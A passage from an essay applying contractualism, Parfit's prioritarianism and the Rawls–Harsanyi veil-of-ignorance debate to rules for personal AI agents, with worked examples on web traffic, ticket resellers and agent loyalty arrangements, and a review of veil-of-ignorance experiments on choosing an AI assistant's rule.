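The one-second delay is invented, and measurements of the real load from personal agents are scarce. The platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times the traffic of a person, but this figure is hearsay. If it were typical, and 5% of a website's million daily visitors switched to agents, those agents would produce as much traffic as a million people. The other 950,000 visitors would still come, so the total load would nearly double. Training-data scrapers still cause most automated traffic, though, so personal agents account for little of the slowdown in websites so far. Comparable figures for the applications and complaints that agents file are even harder to find.

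Pattison and colleagues recount *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), in which an auction-comparison company ran a crawler that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The court treated the crawling as a trespass on eBay's property and ordered the company to stop. One crawler of that size would hardly have slowed anyone down, but 66 of them would have produced as much traffic as all of eBay's other visitors.

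Three years later, California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel against a man who had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers. A website slowed by requests from a million people's agents might struggle to win such a case against any one of them. Courts that look for damage from a single defendant can miss the harm that many small acts cause together, just as we miss it when we judge one act at a time.

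### Where general principles stop helping

Judging principles instead of individual acts solves the one-second case because each person gains and loses as much as everyone else. Each person's loss equals the average loss, so contractualists reach the utilitarian verdict without adding up different people's complaints. They can't do this when a few people gain and everyone else loses.

Suppose 1,000 people run swarms of agents that watch ticket websites all day, and each makes $5,000 a year by reselling tickets. Leaving aside the effect on ticket prices, the extra traffic wastes ten minutes a year for each of 10 million other people, which we'll value at $2.50 per person. The practice costs $25 million a year and earns $5 million. It still seems to pass the contractualist test, even as a general principle, because a ban would cost each reseller $5,000 a year, while allowing it costs nobody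 else more than $2.50.

A contractualist could test a broader principle that lets agents cause small harms to many people whenever their principals gain a lot. Many practices would fall under it, and the harms to each person would add up. But an ordinary person would lose more than $5,000 a year only if there were over 2,000 practices like ticket-watching, which together would take up two weeks of their time. With fewer, the broader principle passes too.

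Perhaps people can object to how the burden arises as well as to its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that survives as long as 90% of people keep off it. If only a privileged racial minority may walk on the grass, everyone else can object, even if the alternative is that nobody may walk on it. Ticket buyers could likewise say the resellers have taken over something everyone shares. That complaint is fair, but it is weaker than the one about the lawn if anybody may run a swarm, and it doesn't obviously outweigh $5,000.

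Harms that occur only past a threshold cause less trouble. Suppose a benefits office's website crashes if it gets more than a million requests an hour, and on the first of the month agents send 1.5 million in an hour. Nobody has a complaint about any particular agent, since the site would have crashed without its request. But a principle that lets all agents send requests freely leads to the crash, and someone who can't pay their rent as a result has a serious complaint of their own, so we don't need to add up different people's complaints.

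The principle that should replace it is harder to state. Two-thirds of the agents could have used the site safely, so telling all of them to stay away would be a waste. They need a fair way to take turns, and without one, an agent that stays away does not help the person with the unpaid rent.

### Letting numbers break ties

Scanlon never meant the number of people affected to be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to die, so if we compare the complaints one at a time they tie, and it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin.

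Scanlon's tie-breaking argument was supposed to avoid this. If there were one swimmer on each rock, their claims would balance. If one rock has more people and the lifeguard still tosses a coin, the extra people have made no difference to the decision. To give their lives any weight, the lifeguard must save the larger group.

Michael Otsuka objects, as van Gils explains, that there are other ways to give people weight. With one swimmer on one rock and two on the other, the lifeguard could hold a lottery that gives the pair a two-thirds chance of rescue. The additional swimmer then affects the odds without deciding who is rescued. Kamm (2005), who has also defended counting the numbers, examines the dispute in *Aggregation and two moral methods*. Scanlon has since withdrawn his argument and now thinks that the number of people can help determine whether a rejection is reasonable, although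 nobody can cite that number as their own complaint.

Even a sound version would settle few disputes about agents. If an agent has to delay either one stranger or five by a minute, the individual stakes are equal, and it should delay the one. But they are far from equal when a reseller has $5,000 at stake and a ticket buyer has $2.50.

### Complaints close enough in size

A complete ban on aggregation is hard to accept when the smaller complaints are still serious. Van Gils changes the World Cup case so that switching off the transmitter gives every viewer a painful electric shock, a little weaker than the ones Jones is getting. If complaints can't be added together, we must still rescue Jones, even if doing so shocks a hundred million people.

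Scanlon suggested that we might add smaller harms together and weigh them against a larger one if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Blindness might be relevant to death, for example, but missing half an hour of television is not relevant to extreme pain. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) developed this idea into a rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims. As Mann (2022) explains in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, we compare each claim with the strongest claim it competes against and ignore it if it is too weak by comparison. We then add up the remaining claims and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

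The rule needs a way to decide which claims are too weak. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) proposes counting a claim only if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest rival claim. Most of us could sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of their legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would rather avoid a headache. According to Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Kamm ignores very small claims because considering harm to someone else's finger would disrespect a dying person.

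Limited aggregation protects the woman in hiding, since we couldn't sympathise with someone who put a minute a year ahead of her safety. It works less well for the ticket resellers. A loss of $2.50 is probably not relevant to a loss of $5,000, so the ten million small losses don't count and the practice is allowed. Suppose instead that the same $5 million from the same traffic is split among 250,000 resellers, who make $20 each. A loss of $2.50 plausibly is relevant to a loss of $20, so all the small losses now count. They total $25 million, which outweighs the resellers' gains, and the practice is ruled out. The view is therefore more lenient when the gains go to fewer people, which seems backwards.

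Philosophers have found other problems with it. Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that no view of this kind can be adequate. Another of Horton's arguments, the "fatal dilemma", does not involve risk. Hart restates it using a hospital that can treat only one of two wards. Assume that five lost limbs outweigh one death, that no number of lost fingers outweighs a death, and that 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia.

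Suppose a hospital can save the patients in only one of two wards. One holds a dying man, and the other holds 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. The hospital should save the man. Then 100 people facing paraplegia join his ward, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other. On some versions of limited aggregation, the hospital should now switch wards, because the five limbs outweigh the death and the fingers outweigh the paraplegia. It should switch even though the man's ward gained more patients, with worse injuries. Hart thinks this result is devastating for any version that implies it, but that other versions can avoid it.

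Those other versions also produce an odd result. When the wards are separate, saving the five limbs takes priority over preventing the death, and saving the fingers takes priority over preventing the paraplegia. When the hospital merges the wards, preventing the death and the paraplegia takes priority over saving the limbs and fingers. Hart argues that every form of limited aggregation produces reversals like this, and that we can live with them. A football team can be weaker in every position and still win because its players work well together. Claims can also affect one another, since a claim to be saved from death can change whether smaller claims count at all.

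The analogy helps explain the reversal, but anyone making rules for agents still faces the problem. A regulator could approve two practices, each on its merits, and then find that it should have rejected them as a package. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) shows that a series of decisions can create this kind of problem even without risk. Wu blames certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and thinks we can keep limited aggregation if we reject those principles.

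With three options, the rule can also produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Mann considers a choice between saving one person from death, 100 from serious injury and a million from headaches. The 100 injuries outweigh the death, and the million headaches outweigh the injuries. But headaches are irrelevant to a death, so saving the life beats preventing the headaches. Voorhoeve's rule ignores the headaches whenever any option would save a life, so it favours preventing the injuries. Mann thinks this gives the wrong answer in other cases and would compare the options two at a time.

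Van Gils concludes that the relevance approach works only when at most two groups have competing claims. An overloaded public website can easily have more, since the people waiting might need emergency payments, medical appointments or parking permits. Van Gils would rather have a theory that works for any number of groups, and accepts that it can't guarantee Scanlon's verdict about Jones.

### Parfit's revision

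Parfit thinks Scanlon misdiagnosed the mistake utilitarians make. In his view, utilitarians are right that the number of people affected matters, but wrong to think it makes no difference how benefits and burdens are distributed. He argues for this with two medical cases.

In the first case, Jack is 25 and will die at 30 without treatment, while some other patients of the same age will live to 70. Doctors can either give Jack 40 more years or give each of the others five more. Most people would help Jack, at least if there were only a dozen or so others. In the second case, everybody will die at 30. Doctors can either give Jack 40 more years or give Jack and the others five more years each. On the simplest form of Scanlon's view, they should give Jack the 40 years, even if there are a million others. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false, and would choose the five years each even if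 there were only six or seven others.

Jack's gain relative to each other person's is the same in both cases, but he would be far worse off than the others in the first case and no worse off in the second. Parfit therefore proposes that Scanlon drop the ban on aggregation and hold that people have stronger complaints the worse off they are.

On this view, the ticket buyers can object as a group, and their $25 million loss outweighs the resellers' $5 million gain unless the resellers are considerably worse off than the buyers. Suppose we replace the resellers with 1,000 disabled tenants whose agents constantly search for accessible flats, and each tenant gains $5,000 a year from the searches. The searches would be justified if each dollar mattered more than five times as much to a tenant as to a person the searches delay. That might be true for tenants who can't move around in their current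 homes.

But Jones may lose again. If the extra weight he gets for being badly off is finite, enough viewers will outweigh him. Parfit says the patients in the second case can appeal to their total because each would gain five years, which is a significant benefit. One could extend this and say that fifteen minutes of football is never significant enough to count. But then ten minutes a year on a ticket website probably isn't either, and the resellers win.

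The table compares the approaches, assuming that the resellers are no worse off than anyone else and that even very small losses count under Parfit's revision.

| Practice | Single acts, no aggregation | General principles, no aggregation | Limited aggregation | Parfit's revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling addresses saves 10 million people a minute each but exposes one woman to violence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless there are enough users |
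| A million agents each cost everyone a second and gain their own principal ten minutes | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1,000 resellers gain $5,000 each and 10 million people lose $2.50 each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 250,000 resellers gain $20 each and 10 million people lose $2.50 each | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

No approach gives the most intuitive answer in every case without some other drawback. For rules about agents, the least bad option is probably to add up complaints when only money or time is at stake, but not to let the total outweigh violence or destitution. This would still have some of the problems of limited aggregation, since somebody has to decide where destitution begins.

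### What small sacrifices add up to

Burdens also accumulate for people who have to help others. Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires them to help when the sacrifice is no more than moderate. Most people now rarely come across a particular stranger whom $50 would save from eviction. An agent with access to the web and its principal's money could find one every day, and paying each time would cost the principal $18,250 a year.

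Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, casts doubt on the natural reply that the total is too much to ask even if no single payment is. She argues that in the world as it is, contractualist duties to people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her Stringent Principle, which requires even a great sacrifice, such as most of one's income and much of one's spare time, to prevent something very bad. Even after we add up everything the giver loses, someone facing an agonising death stands to lose more, and so has the stronger complaint.

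Ashford thinks that utilitarianism would become much less demanding if the world improved, while contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. The ban on aggregation helps make contractualism so demanding, because as long as one person faces something terrible, it makes no difference how many others would have to make smaller sacrifices to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Thomas Nagel's bleaker conclusion that, in the present state of the world, there may be no principle of aid that nobody could reasonably reject, because any principle will either require too much of the rich or do too little for the poor.

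If Ashford's principle applied to what agents do with their principals' money, bounded loyalty would come close to impartiality. Scanlon would resist this by appealing to security, since people need to be able to count on keeping what they have. But he also warns against discussing demandingness only from the position of people well off enough to make sacrifices. We also have to ask whether the people who would go without help have enough reason to accept that.

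Scanlon's discussion of the pond where children keep falling in suggests that someone who often walks past has a reason to press for a fence or a lifeguard. Either would be less of a burden than endless individual rescues and might protect the children better. Users whose agents keep finding tenants on the edge of eviction have a similar reason to support a hardship fund. If 100,000 tenants a year needed $50 each, 10 million users could cover all of them for 50 cents each. Scanlon leaves open how much each passer-by must do until the fence is built.

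## What parties behind the veil of ignorance would choose

Under Scanlon's test, a ticket reseller and a ticket buyer each speak for themselves, and somebody then has to weigh a loss of $5,000 against many losses of $2.50. John Rawls avoided that kind of comparison by asking which principles people would pick for their society if none of them knew whether they would turn out to be the reseller, the buyer or a tenant facing eviction.

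### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls calls this imaginary situation the original position. The parties to it choose behind a veil of ignorance that hides almost all particular facts. They don't know their class, wealth, talents or intelligence, what they value in life, or whether they enjoy taking risks. They also don't know which generation they belong to or how rich their society is. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology.

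Since the parties all know the same things and reason equally well, an argument that convinces one convinces everybody, and they have nothing to bargain over. Rawls therefore treats the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. Anyone can take up this point of view by leaving out arguments that depend on knowing who they are. The owner of the best agent on the market, for example, can't support unrestricted loyalty on the grounds that it would get him a flat.

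The parties don't know what they want from life, but Rawls says they want primary goods whatever their aims turn out to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these include basic freedoms, opportunities, money, and the authority that comes with jobs and offices. They also include the social bases of self-respect, Rawls's term for the features of a society that let people feel that they and their plans matter. The parties want plenty of these goods and don't envy people who have more. They still have to care how good other people's agents are, because a rival's better agent can cut a household's chance of getting a flat from 10% to 7%.

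An AI agent is an awkward primary good because some of its benefits depend on having a better agent than other people have. *Agentic Inequality* proposes treating access to agents as a primary good, but leaves open whether governments should offer a public agent or subsidise private ones. Either policy would help people claim benefits or answer a landlord's letter. But when 1,000 households compete for 100 flats, giving them all better agents doesn't increase the number who get one. Freedom of speech, by contrast, can be increased for everyone at once.

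In his later work, Rawls described the parties as trustees, each acting for one citizen and unable to sacrifice that citizen's interests for anyone else's. They are, in effect, loyal agents. None of them is trying to help everyone, but their choice is fair because they don't know whom they represent. A real AI agent knows whom it serves, so the fairness has to come from the rules it works under.

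Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and speech, political rights and the protection of the rule of law. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if people have fair equality of opportunity to reach the better positions, and only if the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle.

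He reaches it by starting from equal shares. Nobody behind the veil can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less. But if some inequality would make everyone better off, the parties would be foolish to refuse it, and whoever gains least from it has something like a veto. For example, a company could sell better agents to rich customers if their subscriptions paid for basic agents that left poor people better off than any other arrangement would.

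The principles come in a strict order. Extra income can't make up for a loss of basic liberty, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. If people without agents could no longer get a fair hearing in court, Rawls's parties would reject the arrangement, whatever its effect on incomes.

### Why Rawls's parties play safe

Rawls compares the parties' reasoning to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Someone might design a society this way if an enemy were going to assign them their place in it. The parties don't believe they have such an enemy, and Rawls says that maximin is a poor guide to most uncertain choices. He thinks it suits this one because of three unusual features:

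- The parties have no basis for estimating probabilities. They know neither how likely they are to occupy each position nor much about what the positions are.
- They care little about getting more than maximin guarantees. The two principles already secure their liberties and a satisfactory standard of living.
- The alternatives have outcomes they could hardly accept. A society that maximised well-being might take away some people's liberty to benefit the rest.

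According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later decided that the lack of probabilities played only a minor part in his argument. The encyclopedia compares the choice to buying insurance, which people do without being timid. Behind the veil, even a keen gambler has reason to protect their liberties, since they might be born into a repressive society that bans gambling.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

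Harsanyi published his version of the veil in 1953 and drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He thought that people in the original position should maximise their expected utility, roughly the well-being they can expect on average, and that this yields a highly satisfactory moral theory.

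Rawls sets out the reasoning through a newcomer who can choose which of several societies to join. If she knows her own abilities and has detailed information about each society, she can foresee fairly well how she would do. If she is unsure which job her talents would get her, she can estimate her chances and weigh each outcome by its probability. Finally, suppose she knows nothing about her abilities, her tastes or her future position. She now assumes that she is equally likely to become any of the society's n members, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If their levels of well-being are u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, she can expect

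(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

which is the society's average well-being. So she should join the society with the highest average.

The equal chances come from the principle of insufficient reason, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no evidence favoring any of them. Rawls's parties refuse to rely on that principle for so important a decision.

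### Do AI agents belong to the basic structure?

Rawls designed his principles for the basic structure of society, the major institutions that assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. His examples include the constitution, competitive markets, private property and the family. He warned that the principles might not work for private associations or the informal customs of everyday life. A rule about how an AI shopping assistant haggles looks closer to these than to the basic structure.

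Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI already shapes the basic structure when institutions use it to decide who gets parole, welfare, housing or a loan. He draws on Rawls for two reasons to apply principles of justice to a practice. The first is that the practice profoundly affects people's life chances. The second is that the institutions governing individual transactions must preserve background justice, because a long series of these transactions can leave some people so badly off that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer.

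Gabriel's clearest examples are systems that institutions use to make decisions about people, while a loyal agent works for one person. He is less sure about AI outside the main institutions, such as search and recommendation systems. He thinks these probably affect people deeply enough, but that it is less clear they matter for background justice.

Personal agents seem to meet the background-justice condition more easily than search engines do, because they carry out the transactions. In Anthropic's office market, buyers and sellers with the weaker model lost roughly an eighth of the price. That hardly matters for one used bicycle, but a similar loss on rent, wages and insurance, repeated over a lifetime, would separate people into classes. Too few people use personal agents in late 2026 for the agents to determine how everyone else lives, but if agents came to handle most tenancies and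 job applications, the rules they follow would belong to the basic structure about as clearly as contract law does.

Someone could accept all this and still object that loyalty is a matter of individual conduct. In Rawls's theory, the parties first choose principles for institutions and then principles for individuals, which include keeping promises, helping people in need and not injuring anyone. Whether a seller's agent should mention a slipping gearbox seems to fall under the principles for individuals.

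Part of the question belongs there, but laws are needed to settle who gets an agent, whether landlords and courts must deal with agents, and who pays for the harm they do. Rawls's ordering also gives a reason to settle these institutional questions first. He says it would make little difference if the parties chose many natural duties, such as not injuring others, earlier. But obligations that arise from promises and roles depend on institutions, and he holds that nobody can have an obligation to an unjust institution. A company's obligation to supply a loyal agent arises from a promise, so how much loyalty it owes its customers depends partly on whether the whole system of agents is just.

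As Gabriel points out, the parties in the original position don't know what technology their society has, so they can't vote on AI agents at all. Rawls brings in such facts gradually, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains. After the parties choose their principles, imaginary delegates write a constitution, ideal legislators make laws, and judges, officials and citizens apply them. The legislators know the relevant facts about their society and are the ones who apply the difference principle, so a rule about agents would normally come up at their stage. Putting such a rule directly to people behind a veil is a simplification, and it allows them to know how many people have good agents, which Rawls's original parties can't know.

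### Four arrangements compared

Suppose 20% of people have strong agents, 60% have ordinary ones, and 20% have no effective agent, perhaps because they can't afford one or because agents work poorly in their language. The parties must choose one of four arrangements without knowing which group they will be in. The scores below are invented and, for now, represent both primary goods, which Rawls would measure, and well-being, which Harsanyi would measure.

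| Arrangement | Strong agent (20%) | Ordinary agent (60%) | No effective agent (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human advocates | 70 | 40 | 30 | 44 |
| Unrestricted loyalty | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Bounded loyalty with a guaranteed agent | 75 | 58 | 45 | 58.8 |
| Impartial agents | 55 | 50 | 47 | 50.4 |

In the baseline, people rely on paid human advocates, and the same three groups have good help, some help and hardly any. Unrestricted loyalty leaves the bottom group worse off than in the baseline because its members face other people's agents alone. With bounded loyalty, the law gives the bottom group a basic agent. Impartial agents bring the groups' scores close together, but nobody has an advocate they can count on. Each average weights the scores by group size, so the average for unrestricted loyalty is 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 60.

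Harsanyi's newcomer would choose unrestricted loyalty, which has the highest average. Someone following maximin would choose impartial agents, whose worst score, 47, is the highest of the four. A third person might require that nobody fall below 40 and then choose the highest average. That rules out paid advocates and unrestricted loyalty, so this person would choose bounded loyalty, which has a higher average than impartial agents.

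All three people are behind the same veil and see the same figures. Because they don't know their own positions, they can't favour themselves, but they still have to decide how to handle risk, and their choice of arrangement here depends on that decision.

The choice also depends on facts about the worst-off group. Suppose impartial agents turn out to serve some people badly, such as those who have trouble making a good claim understood, and the bottom score is 43 instead of 47. Someone following maximin would then switch to bounded loyalty, where the worst score is 45. People who disagree about whether impartial agents are just could therefore be disagreeing about how well those agents serve this group, and experiments could help to settle that.

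Harsanyi's result is fragile too. If the group with no effective agent made up 25% of the population instead of 20%, with 55% having ordinary agents, bounded loyalty would have a slightly higher average than unrestricted loyalty, 58.15 compared with 58. Maximin would give the same answer even if only one person in a thousand lacked an effective agent, because the size of the bottom group doesn't affect it.

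The parties would still choose bounded loyalty if the floor were moved from 40 to any other value above 20 and up to 45. They would choose impartial agents if it were 46 or 47, and unrestricted loyalty would become eligible again if it were 20 or less.

A rule between Harsanyi's and maximin would give the worst-off extra weight but not absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a view of this kind to Lara Buchak, and Parfit's revision of Scanlon has a similar effect. The simplest version multiplies the bottom group's scores by a weight before adding up everyone's scores. With the scores in the table, bounded loyalty comes first if the weight is between about 1.25 and 22. Below that range, unrestricted loyalty wins, and above it impartial agents do. Most people who give the worst-off any extra weight would probably choose a weight within that range.

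The comparison is a little unfair to unrestricted loyalty, because only bounded loyalty comes with a guaranteed agent. Suppose the law also guaranteed everyone an agent under unrestricted loyalty, and the scores became 95, 60 and 41. The average would be 63.2 and everyone would be above the floor of 40, so both Harsanyi's newcomer and the person who insisted on a floor would choose unrestricted loyalty. The parties therefore need to know how much of the bottom group's improvement comes from having an agent and how much comes from limits on other people's agents. The bargaining experiments give some reason to think the limits matter, since in one of them, giving a buyer a better agent did little to improve the price the buyer got from a given seller.

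In the contest for 100 flats, the different attitudes to risk lead to the same choice. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 households live in a shelter, and a flat is worth 50 points to each of them but only 10 to each of the others. If all the agents are equally pushy and luck decides, the average gain is 1.08 points per household. If the landlord learns who is in the shelter and houses them first, the average gain is 1.8 points. Harsanyi's newcomer would choose housing them first because the average is higher, and a person following maximin would choose it because the worst-off gain. They disagree only when helping the worst-off takes more points from other people than it gives to the worst-off.

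### Objections to maximin

Maximin is plainly unreasonable for ordinary choices. In an example Rawls himself discusses, one option gives you either nothing or n dollars, and the other gives you either 1/n of a dollar or one dollar. Maximin always favours the second option, because 1/n is more than nothing. If n is a million, you would give up a chance at a million dollars to guarantee at least a ten-thousandth of a cent.

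The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even this could be sensible if you needed that tiny amount to stay alive. Nobody in the original position can renegotiate the terms later, and everything they care about is at stake. That reply works less well for rules about agents, because a legislature could change bad rules the following year, and getting a worse deal on broadband isn't a disaster. Maximin is more reasonable where agents deal with evictions, benefits or criminal charges, because a person may never recover from losing their home or their liberty.

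Critics also object that maximin lets the smallest loss to the worst-off outweigh any gain to everybody else. It would forbid raising better-off people's prospects by a billion dollars if this cost the least advantaged a penny. Rawls answers that such choices don't come up in practice, because his principles work together, and equal liberties, fair opportunity and competition tend to keep inequalities down.

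But the table contains a milder version that could easily come up. Moving from impartial agents to bounded loyalty gives the top group 20 points and the middle group 8, and takes 2 from the bottom group. It seems excessive to let those 2 points decide the choice. A Rawlsian can reply that the difference principle applies to the basic structure as a whole, including taxes. If scores could be transferred like money, taking 3 points from each person in the top group under bounded loyalty and giving them to the bottom group would produce 72, 58 and 48. Everyone would then be better off than with impartial agents.

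Redistribution could also improve the results of unrestricted loyalty. Taking 28 points from each person in the top group would produce 72, 60 and 48, which is better still, but moving that much would be far harder, and money can't replace some losses. Gabriel argues that redistributing wealth afterward isn't enough, because the design of AI systems also affects people's self-respect and social standing. He wants designers to ask whether a system that has become part of a key institution makes the worst-off as well off as any alternative could. Unrestricted loyalty fails even his minimum requirement, that such a system should not make the worst-off worse off, because the bottom group drops from 30 under paid advocates to 20.

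Rawls's argument for maximin applies only when the alternatives have outcomes that people could hardly accept. Unrestricted loyalty may have one, if a score of 20 means losing one's home because no one would argue one's case. But if a score of 45 is an acceptable life, neither bounded loyalty nor impartial agents has such an outcome, and the argument doesn't apply to the choice between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that, for this reason, maximin alone can't justify the difference principle. On his own terms, then, maximin is a good argument against unrestricted loyalty but a poor one for choosing impartial agents over bounded loyalty.

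Rawls called the policy of maximising the average above a floor restricted utility, and admitted that it was much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. His main reply appealed to reciprocity. Under the difference principle, better-off people never gain at the expense of the worst-off, whereas restricted utility lets them do so as long as everyone stays above the floor. He also thought that people would argue endlessly about where to set the floor. One rule he considered sets it at a third of the median income. The median score under unrestricted loyalty is 60, so the same rule would put the floor at 20, the score of people with no effective agent. A floor based on what someone needs for a decent life might well be twice as high. Rawls had further arguments about self-respect and whether people could keep to the agreement.

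Philosophers still disagree about what Rawls's parties would choose. Johan Gustafsson argues that they would not choose the difference principle. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* replies that his models beg the question by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group choosing together.

### Objections to the equal chance

Rawls first objects that Harsanyi has no basis for assuming an equal chance of ending up in each position in society. A newcomer who knows nothing about a society has no evidence that she is as likely to be a landlord as a tenant. Rawls thinks that an irrevocable choice that also binds one's descendants needs a firmer basis than the absence of evidence.

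This complaint is weaker when applied to AI agents. Legislators could use surveys to find out how many people have no effective agent. If the figure were 20%, a citizen picked at random would have a one-in-five chance of being among them. The assumption that each person has an equal chance of being anyone may not need evidence anyway, because we could treat it as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight.

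A deeper problem is that the newcomer has to imagine having other people's values as well as their circumstances. Some people would hate to have software read their post, while others would happily give it access to everything. When she averages over both, she judges each outcome by the standards of whoever experiences it and has no standards of her own. Rawls doubts that the resulting average is meaningful. Harsanyi's supporters could have everyone agree on rules for comparing people's satisfaction, but Rawls objects that this treats the parties as having no fundamental aims to protect. Primary goods avoid the problem because the parties need to compare only people's rights, opportunities and resources.

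The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that utilitarian versions of the veil take people's existing desires as given, including those that an unjust society has produced. This is a practical worry if companies design the agents. A company whose agents had taught users to enjoy constant shopping could cite the users' satisfaction as evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

People's strongest objection is that a high average is no comfort to those at the bottom. Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness, and that he would have chosen that standard behind the veil even at the risk of being a slave. A man with a strong agent could tell a neighbour without one that he would have accepted the same gamble. On Rawls's view, she cannot answer him by saying that she never agreed to it, because nobody actually agrees to anything in the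 original position. She has to show that a rational person there would have refused.

A cautious utilitarian might agree with her. Rawls concedes that if the parties' utilities reflect a strong dislike of risk, as he thinks any normal person's would behind the veil, then maximising average utility can come close to the difference principle, at least for economic benefits. If the scores in the table measure resources, and each extra point matters less to someone who already has many, then the 100 under unrestricted loyalty overstates the benefit. One simple way to adjust for this is to take the square root of each score. Bounded loyalty then averages 7.64 and unrestricted loyalty 7.54, so Harsanyi's newcomer would choose bounded loyalty.

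Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they built different moral ideals into their models, although their disagreement is often mistaken for a technical one about decision theory. Harsanyi gives each party an equal chance of being anyone to express impersonality, in which a person's gains and losses count the same whoever that person is. Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy and reciprocity between people who each have a life of their own. A gain of 20 points for someone with a strong agent can make up for a loss of 20 points to someone with none under Harsanyi's ideal, but not under Rawls's, which entitles the person who loses to ask what the arrangement does for them. How ordinary people choose behind a veil is a separate question that experiments can answer.

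## Experiments on veil and contract reasoning about AI

Nobody can forget who they are, so experimenters testing the veil of ignorance hide only details such as which role a person will play or how much that role will earn. They have mostly used this method to study how people would divide money, but one team has used it to ask what rule an AI system should follow.

### One assistant for four players

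*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom. Each participant played in a group of four and earned a bonus for every tree harvested in their own field. Some fields had many more trees than others. The other three players were bots, although participants knew this beforehand only in the fourth study. Participants chose the rule by which an AI assistant would harvest trees for some of the players. Under one rule, it would collect as many trees as possible, so it worked in the richest fields. Under the other, it would collect trees for the players who started out most disadvantaged. About half the participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterward.

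People behind the veil were more likely to choose helping the worst-off over getting the largest total harvest. *How can we build human values into AI?*, by team members Gabriel and McKee (2023), illustrates this with a chart. The chart's text description gives the share who chose to help the worst-off as almost 75% behind the veil and almost 25% without it, but it also describes the shorter bar as about two times smaller, which doesn't match. The percentages are probably right, because they imply that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were nine times as high behind the veil (3 to 1 instead of 1 to 3), close to the odds ratio of 9.3 that Weidinger and colleagues report for their first study.

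That study had only 239 participants. In the second and third studies, with about 890 each, the odds ratio fell to 2.6 and 2.2. If half the people without a veil favoured the worst-off, ratios of that size would mean that about 70% of those behind the veil did too. The effect is probably real, but considerably smaller than it appears in the chart.

The fifth study found no significant effect, although Gabriel and McKee and *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"* (Dolan, 2023) both describe the preference as consistent across all five studies. Participants in the fifth study saw bar charts of the outcomes, with the rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues think that people may do less moral reasoning without a verbal description of the rules. The analysis also included only 196 people, so the study could easily have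 missed an effect as modest as the one in the larger studies.

These early results came out more than three years before Muse and Dots. Even in the most realistic version, where people steered a figure around a field, the "AI" followed a path recorded in advance.

### Reasons and second thoughts

When the experimenters asked people why they had chosen their rule, those behind the veil were more likely to mention fairness or equality. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't just make them cautious.

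The comparison is a little uneven, because a person who has just chosen to help the most disadvantaged players will naturally call that choice fair, while a general questionnaire about risk is a much less direct guide to any one decision. People in the fourth study also favoured the worst-off, though they knew the other players were bots. Some may have been protecting themselves, or following a habit of fairness even though there was nobody to be fair to.

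After the harvest, the experimenters randomly assigned each person a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but no longer would. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who knew their field kept it.

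This is weaker evidence for the veil than it looks. Players who could see that their field was poor had a selfish reason to choose the rule that helped the worst-off, and would drop it for the same reason when they moved to a rich field. Fewer people behind the veil could have chosen the rule for that reason, so a larger share of them would keep it even if the veil changed nobody's values. The extra round was also hypothetical, so players lost nothing by keeping the rule. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their choice.

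### Why other veils gave other answers

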